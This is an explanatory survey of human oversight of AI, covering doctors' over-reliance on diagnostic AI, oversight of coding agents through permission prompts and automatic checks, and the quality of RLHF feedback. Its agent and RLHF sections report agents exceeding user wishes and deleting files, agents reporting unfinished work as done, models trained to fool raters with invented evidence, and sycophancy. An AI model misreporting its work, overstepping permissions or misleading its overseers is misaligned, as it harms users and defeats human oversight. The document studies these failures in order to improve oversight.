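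Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants forced to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible labels, so every wrong answer matched the AI's, and over-reliance was 48% with forcing and 35% without it. Some of this agreement will have come from participants' own misreading. But the forced group's unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly across the blocks, and anyone in that group who switched to the AI's answer in the last block replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

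The study had 24 people in each group, with wide variation between individuals, so it is weak evidence that forcing does harm. The two groups performed about equally over all four blocks. The study is better evidence that forcing is not a dependable safeguard, at least for this task.

The trust ratings show how far people can be from the match that Lee and See describe. Although the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to zero, average trust dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is still neutral. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. In the forced group, doctors' confidence in their own first answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made these doctors doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

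### Two orders of work with a language model

Everett and colleagues compared the same two orders and got a much more encouraging result. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse a case, tabulate where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy American doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other answered before consulting the AI.

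Doctors scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% with conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

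The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, not from a separate group, so their improvement includes any gain from a second look at the case. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Their explanation is plausible, but 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in this one.

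The transcripts also showed a problem with asking the AI second. The doctors pasted their answers into the system together with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. The doctor's answers evidently influenced the model even though it was instructed to ignore them. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. A designer could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and storing its answer before showing it the doctor's.

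### Why the trials disagree

The most important difference is probably whether people could check the answer. The doctors in Everett's trial had the patient's history and test results in writing and could look things up, while Schlicker's participants could only replay the same recording. If a doctor can't tell whether she is hearing a murmur, recording a guess first gives her no new information about it. The traffic light in the nudge trial did add information, because three models had assessed the recommendation. In signal-detection terms, it could raise sensitivity, whereas making a person record a guess first mainly changes how she uses the evidence she already has.

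The studies also differed in the AI's errors. Everett and colleagues inserted none, and the AI alone scored 87% in their main analysis, so following it was usually a good idea. Their trial therefore helps us understand under-reliance but provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad. Even so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors consulted the AI and rose in 52. In the heart-sound study, a level of trust that suited the first block was dangerous by the last. Such a rapid drop in the AI's reliability is artificial, but a slower one might be even harder to notice.

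Expertise affects whether people can use what they are shown. Schlicker's participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average, and only 17% had worked with digital recordings before. Spitzer's radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and rejected most wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats. However, experience made no difference among Schlicker's participants, so more experienced overseers might not have fixed the problem in that study.

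### When an explanation helps someone check

An explanation helps an overseer verify an output if it points her to something she can check herself faster than she could redo the task, and if the check would give a different result when the output is wrong. Suppose a CT tool reports a bleed and explains that a bright area on slice 14 was absent from the patient's March scan. The radiologist can open both scans in under a minute. If the area is an old calcium deposit, it will also appear in the March scan, and she can reject the flag.

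Suppose the tool reports instead that the brightness and shape of the area are characteristic of fresh bleeding. It could give the same explanation for a calcium deposit it had misread as blood. The explanation may sound expert and accurately describe how the tool reached its answer, but it gives the radiologist only a reason to agree. It may help a specialist who knows that fresh blood rarely has that shape in that place, but merely persuade a trainee, who can judge only whether it sounds right.

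A hospital can test whether an AI's explanations persuade radiologists or help them check its outputs. It can show radiologists right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and count how often they reject right ones (under-reliance) and accept wrong ones (over-reliance). Explanations that persuade will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, as Bansal and colleagues found. Explanations that help radiologists check should reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

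For some outputs, no such explanation exists. A written explanation won't teach a doctor to hear a murmur she can't hear, and she sees too few cases to notice if the AI's error rate doubles. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and vendors are better placed to detect such failures, using tools that track results across many patients. The doctor's screen could then warn her that the AI's recent results are worse than usual, which she could not have worked out from the recordings alone.

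## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The hospital's CT tool produces one result per scan, which a radiologist can check against the scan. An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions with software tools, so its overseer has much more to check. She may see a plan, requests for permission, a log of every program the agent ran, half-finished results and the agent's own summary of its work. An early mistake can spoil the later steps. Some actions leave no trace in the result, so an agent can produce a working program but also delete a file somebody needed.

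The overseer of an agent is usually also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that she has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, judging whether each step is safe and predicting its effects. Most of the evidence on how people cope with this comes from software development.

### One coding task from plan to final review

Suppose a programmer at the hospital asks a coding agent to add a monthly report to the radiology software, showing how often radiologists reject the CT tool's flags. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee work like this. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft, so the interviews mostly describe well-equipped early adopters.

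The programmer can set limits before the agent starts, such as a list of files it must never delete, but she does not know whether the agent will follow them. Some interviewees spent a long time on these settings, while others used the defaults.

The agent then proposes a plan to read the log of flags, count the rejections, display the totals and write tests. She can easily judge much of the plan because she knows what the report is for. If the plan is to count a flag as rejected whenever a radiologist closed it, she can correct that before the agent writes any code. But she can't tell from the plan what the agent will do if older log entries turn out to use a different format. Interviewees still tended to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done.

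During the work, the agent asks for permission to run commands, and often she can tell from the request only that the command is of a familiar kind. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, which she would have to open the script to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect.

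She could also follow the log. Interviewees rarely did, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks they gave agents were small and soon finished. Interviewees instead noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Agents often state their reasoning as they go, but one interviewee estimated that about 10% of the time the agent gave a confident but wrong explanation of why it had done something.

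When the tests pass, she knows that the program does what the tests check. If the agent wrote the tests with the same mistaken idea of what counts as a rejection, the report will pass with the wrong totals. Interviewees often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though several said this depends on how good the tests are.

The person overseeing an agent also has to verify its closing summary. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 41% said they often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

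In the final review she compares the old and new code line by line. She can see every change to the program, but not actions that left it unchanged, such as reading a file of patients' names. Because she didn't write the code, it takes her longer to understand. If she asks for a correction, she has to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts too. Her review is also limited by her expertise. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

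### How many overseers forty agents need

In this invented example, the hospital runs 40 agents. Each makes 15 requests for approval an hour, and a proper check takes 30 seconds.

- 40 agents × 15 requests = 600 requests an hour
- 600 requests × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours of checking every hour

The hospital therefore needs five full-time overseers, each deciding 120 requests an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. They would have no time to rest or to remind themselves what each agent was doing. Requests also arrive unevenly, so with exactly five people, agents would have to wait in a queue.

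The hospital could instead install a filter, either a set of rules or another AI model, that sends a tenth of the requests to people and allows the rest. Checking 60 requests takes half an hour, so one overseer has time to spare. But the filter allows 540 requests an hour that no person sees. Suppose six of the 600 requests are dangerous, and the filter sends five of them to the overseer and allows the sixth, which she has no chance to stop. If she stops 70% of the five she sees, she stops 3.5 of the six on average, or 58%.

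This may still be safer than having people check everything. Five overseers who saw all 600 requests would have to stop more than 58% of the dangerous ones to do better. Only one in 100 of those requests would be dangerous, compared with one in 12 for the overseer behind the filter, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention and makes her more likely to approve the next one without thinking, so beyond some point, sending her more requests makes the system less safe.

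The overseer can use some of her spare time to check the filter. Reviewing 20 allowed requests would take ten minutes of each hour. At that rate she would find one of the filter's mistakes about every 27 hours, and only after the agent had acted. The mistakes she found could reveal a pattern for the hospital's systemic overseers to fix, but finding them would not prevent the harm each one caused.

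### Permission prompts in practice

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. Much of the data on it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent used to ask by default before every file change and command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which an automatic check reviews actions in the user's place, and in August it made this the default for individual and team subscribers.

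Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These acceptance rates don't show how carefully users read the prompts, since most requests are probably harmless. Users may reject plans more often because plans need changing more often.

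A test with a known danger is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overseers in the example above would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

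The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had rejected six of the 116 it missed, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers, who were not working on their own projects, may have read less carefully than a programmer who could lose her own database. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas the danger of many real actions depends on what the user meant. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its employees wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees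 that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test would still have gone ahead.

Being careful in other ways does not seem to protect people from approving actions too quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). Heavy users may hear of more problems, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and don't measure how many harmful actions developers let through.

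### Four ways to use the overseer's attention

| Approach | When the overseer checks | What she can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every action | Whether the command looks acceptable | Approval fatigue |
| Approval by risk and reversibility | Before actions that are serious or hard to undo | The consequences of a few important actions | Dangerous actions that the filter allows |
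| Batch review | After the agent finishes a unit of work | Whether related changes fit together and meet the request | Too late for anything she can't undo |
| Monitoring with interruption | Whenever she chooses | Whether the agent is going in the wrong direction | She has to notice in time |

Sorting by reversibility could save overseers a lot of attention, because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that use its models, and Claude classified 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, the hospital's 40 agents would make about five requests an hour. One overseer could spend five minutes on each, ten times as long as before, and still use less than half her time. Auto mode sorts actions similarly. It allows edits to files inside the project without a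 check, because users can inspect and undo them later, but it checks most commands and anything outside the project.

Letting users write an agent's permission rules may not protect them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule-setters saw fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 on average instead of 18), but their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Participants had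 approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were very different, but Yan's participants also had only 18 prompts to answer, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. This fits the idea that people check much better when requests are few and problems are common, conditions a good filter would create.

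Many users say they want something like batch review. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting a coding agent's autonomy, reports that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to confirming everything at the end. These preferences don't show that people catch more errors this way, and a batch can be too big. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files.

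Experienced users seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions switched off manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude). Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

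However, people seem to interrupt agents more often to correct them than to prevent harm. The most common reason, again as classified by Claude, was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Monitoring probably works better for keeping an agent on course than for stopping a single harmful action, which may take less than a second.

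The design of the permission prompt matters in all of these approaches. After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired.

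Combining the approaches seems sensible for the hospital's monthly report. The programmer would approve the plan, the agent would stop before any action she could not undo, and she would review the code in pieces small enough to understand. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

All four approaches need an overseer who can still judge what she sees. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents undermine this ability, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and their many routine requests encourage quick approval. As in the irony Bainbridge described, a more capable agent also leaves the overseer with less practice for the rare cases when she must step in. If developers then train agents on her hasty approvals, the agents may become harder to oversee.

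The evidence is better for fatigue than for long-term loss of skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but a break might have restored their attention. The position paper has no experiments of its own, and for long-term loss of skill it relies on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. It also draws on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but these are not fully independent support because Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

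Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of measures. The first two are mainly for agent developers, and the last three are mainly for the organisations that use agents. The third, behavioural monitoring, involves both.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; answering a question before approving; verifying a step before a consequential action | Mixed results from experiments on single AI recommendations |
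| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; batch review; automatic checks | Anthropic tested an automatic check and Yan tested user-written rules; support for batch review is mostly users' preferences |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and rejection rates; seeded errors; audits | Anthropic's test used a seeded error to measure attention, but not to improve it |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output; learning to notice one's own fatigue | Doctors with AI training still did worse when given faulty advice |
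| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation, shifts | Older research on long watches; the best timing for agent overseers is unknown |
| Role design | Choosing qualified overseers; separating them from people who benefit from approval; removing output targets | Mainly theoretical argument |

Two of the monitoring measures are new proposals. One tracks whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires.

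Behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data in performance reviews. People may adapt to being measured, for example by leaving a prompt open for a minute before approving it. Separating roles means someone other than the programmer approves the agent's actions. That person has less reason to approve them without checking but knows less about what the programmer wanted, and the hospital has to pay for the extra time. Breaks, rotation and seeded errors have the advantage that they don't depend on the overseer noticing that her own judgement has declined.

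The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the two tools is real, but some of the evidence for the decline is weak, since the self-reports Mitchell and colleagues cite include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Anthropic's usage data show that people do adapt, but not whether they get better at catching harmful actions.

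The second objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that a tired user won't read the explanations closely and that no interface can give her a break or a different job. Anthropic's test gives their reply some support, since the testers missed even plainly dangerous commands.

The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences does not help if those people prefer outputs that make them less critical.

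Anthropic found that an automatic check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. For routine commands, organisations may well do better to improve the check than to support the people. However, the testers had none of the support that Mitchell and colleagues propose, so the test doesn't show how well people could do with it. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

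## Collecting human feedback for training

People who rate a model's answers during training need time, knowledge and a clear task, just as overseers do, but their mistakes spread further. A rater's choice between two answers can affect everything the model later writes, including the summaries and permission requests that other people will have to check, while a programmer who approves an agent's command affects only that action.

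### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose the hospital wants a language model that explains scan reports to patients. Its developers start with a base model that can already write passable explanations, and improve it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For each scan report, raters choose the better of two explanations, A and B. From these choices the reward model learns to give every explanation a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

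P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If both explanations score the same, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 2.20 points higher, the probability is 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

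Finally, the developers train the language model to write explanations that earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for reward. If the base model writes A and B equally often and A scores one point higher, the trained model writes A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A modest preference among raters can therefore become something the model does almost every time.

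### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer A, so the reward gap should be ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. Suppose also that 20% of the labels flip at random, perhaps because tired raters click the wrong button.

- Observed share for A: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74
- Inferred reward gap: ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05

A still wins, but the reward model has lost more than half of the gap. More raters make it more certain which answer comes out ahead, but more labels of the same quality won't restore the gap, because A's share will settle at 74%, not 90%. Developers who know the flip rate can correct for it: (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.90.

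Adding more raters doesn't help if they share a bias. Suppose 60% of raters choose explanation B because it reads more smoothly than A, even though B leaves out the follow-up scan the patient needs. The table shows how often a majority vote picks A, the better explanation, in each case.

| Number of raters | Random flips (74% choose A) | Shared bias (40% choose A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% |
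| 11 | 96% | 25% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 2% |

With a shared bias, each extra rater makes the developers more confident in the wrong answer.

Real raters' mistakes seem partly correlated. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about five ratings, and the majority was right for 80.6% of the sentences. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences probably misled many raters.

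### Why raters get it wrong

Unclear instructions can make raters disagree even when they want the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the hospital's raters disagree for this reason, the developers should rewrite the instructions. Asking each rater twice would not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer both times.

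Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. The ratings of the "Hello" reply come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of chatbot ratings from many countries, where scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs.

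The PRISM figure may overstate the problem. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, participants rated up to four models' replies to their opening message, so the same plain greeting could reasonably score low next to a warmer one and high next to a rude one. Choosing between two answers, as most RLHF raters do, is also easier than scoring them, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences.

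Removing the inconsistent raters can also change which prompts are judged harmful. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who leaves them out gets stricter data, but it's still unknown whether that would produce a better model.

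Raters may also lack expertise. A lay rater can tell whether an explanation of a scan is clear but not whether it is right. Practice helps with some tasks. In a later round of the DeepMind study, the pool of workers had more fact-checking experience, and their unaided accuracy was 82.7%.

Asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check on quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the person had picked it. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. They had made their original choices before the swap, so this doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. But it indicates that a plausible justification doesn't prove the rater had a good reason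 when choosing.

Developers can easily overlook bad labels. Wu randomly flipped labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one, roughly consistent with the calculation above. But with 10% flipped, the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people had chosen fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors only that accuracy would probably not notice a problem.

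### Models that learn to convince raters

If raters reward answers that look right, a model can earn more reward by making wrong answers more convincing. In the best-known experiment on this, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

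Across three set-ups, RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People's approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Their approval of wrong answers about the stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one set-up and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

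Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the story task were never given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the language model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

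They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and are more useful as a warning about training in which no part of the reward depends on the facts. The hospital would come close to training that way if its raters judged explanations without seeing the scan reports.

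*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects using a different method. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, but on a test set called Marketplace the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They had a model answer questions that contained a mistake, writing 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced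 it on the others, so RLHF can also make a model more truthful if corrections score higher.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. The method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they have not tested whether their version preserves the other benefits of RLHF. They also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the people asking may hold the false belief themselves.

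In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Willison (2025) quotes the company's early assessment that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had rated it well.

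### Can careless approvals train an agent?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers' approvals could affect agents in the same way. A tired overseer might approve a fluent plan without studying it. If the developers count her approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which give future overseers less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer means someone has checked the plan.

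Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and researchers have demonstrated only parts of it. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command showed that people approve carelessly, especially late in a session. OpenAI trained an update on users' approval, which probably made the model worse, but those users were rating conversations, not authorising actions. None of these studies trained an agent on permission decisions or measured whether such an agent makes its overseers less careful.

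Developers could test the missing part by training one agent on every approval and another only on approvals from people who had recently caught a seeded error, then counting how many mistakes new overseers catch in each agent's plans. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approval signals against an independent measure of oversight quality before relying on them for training.

Replacing human raters with AI models might remove fatigue but not the tendency to please. Wu tested language models as judges of chatbot answers. When the experimenter applied explicit social pressure after the models had chosen, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

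### Giving raters evidence or a verdict

Developers can use AI to help raters instead of replacing them. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and on average it was more accurate than the human raters. But it was correct on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the majority answer from unaided raters was correct on 71.3% of them. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

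The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters in some of these groups were right on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
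| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's verdicts with reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters could apparently draw a different conclusion from the quotations than the AI had, which is harder after reading the AI's verdict and reasoning.

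With a majority vote of raters who saw the quotations, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. The quotations may not explain all of this improvement, because these raters took part in a later round and some had already practised in earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues ran a further round with more experienced raters, combining the AI with unaided people achieved 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new ones.

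For the hospital's project, this suggests showing raters the original scan report and relevant medical guidance, hiding any AI verdict at least until they have chosen, and retesting the help every few months. Jain and colleagues measured how accurate the ratings were but did not train a model on them, so the benefit to the finished model is still an assumption.

### Letting the public write the rules

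Even with better tools, developers must decide whose preferences the raters should represent. PRISM recruited 1,500 crowdworkers across 75 countries, including census-matched samples in the UK and US. Before talking to any chatbot, participants described their values and wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. They then chose their own conversation topics, though the organisers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects. Because each rating is linked to a profile, researchers can see whether disagreements follow group lines. But all the participants spoke English, and each country had only 20 on average, so PRISM is more reliable for studying differences between people than for representing a country's population.

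Collective Constitutional AI gives the public a more direct role. In ordinary Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers, which replaces much of the human rating. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. In the collective version, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers selected proposals based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

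The public's influence still depended on the researchers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) credits four of its authors with turning the public's statements into principles. *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A participant whose rule won the vote therefore couldn't be sure that it had changed the model's behaviour.

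### Who decides when groups disagree

Ordinary RLHF tends to favour the majority, even if nobody chose that. Suppose 60% of patients want an explanation of their scan to include survival odds and 40% do not. The reward gap between the two versions is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. In the idealised model that Shapira and colleagues analyse, strong optimisation (β = 10) of a base model that includes the odds half the time would produce a model that includes them 98% of the time. The minority would almost never get the explanation they wanted, even though the raters' labels were accurate.

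Personalisation could solve this problem, and *PRISM-X* studies how to fine-tune models for individual users. The hospital's model could ask each patient, which works because the choice mainly affects the person who makes it. Personalisation isn't suitable when one person's preference can harm someone else, such as when deciding whether a chatbot should give dangerous instructions.

In such cases somebody has to choose a rule for everyone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule, which means minorities can be outvoted. A developer could instead adopt only principles that most members of every group support. That would protect minorities, but it would leave the model without a public rule on the most divisive questions, which the developer would then decide alone.

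## How interdisciplinary teams work together

The people who settle such questions at a developer have different training. At the vendor of the CT tool, engineers choose the model, designers lay out the screen and lawyers write the instructions that the hospital must follow. Each decision limits the others. If the engineers make the tool more sensitive, for example, the screen has to hold more alerts and the radiologist needs more time.

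| Profession | What it contributes | What it usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Knowledge of the data and of what a model can output | Type of model, training method, alert threshold |
| Human-factors specialists | Studies of the work and of the limits of attention | Acceptable workload, how to measure overseers' performance |
| Interface designers | Mock-ups and prototypes | What the screen shows first, which controls it offers |
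| Domain experts, such as radiologists | Knowledge of which errors matter and how to recognise them | Correct readings for training and test scans, clinical rules |
| Safety and legal staff | Hazard analysis, knowledge of the law | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, what to document |
| Representatives of affected people | Experience of what errors and delays do to patients | Often nothing; at best, the tool's purpose and the route for complaints |

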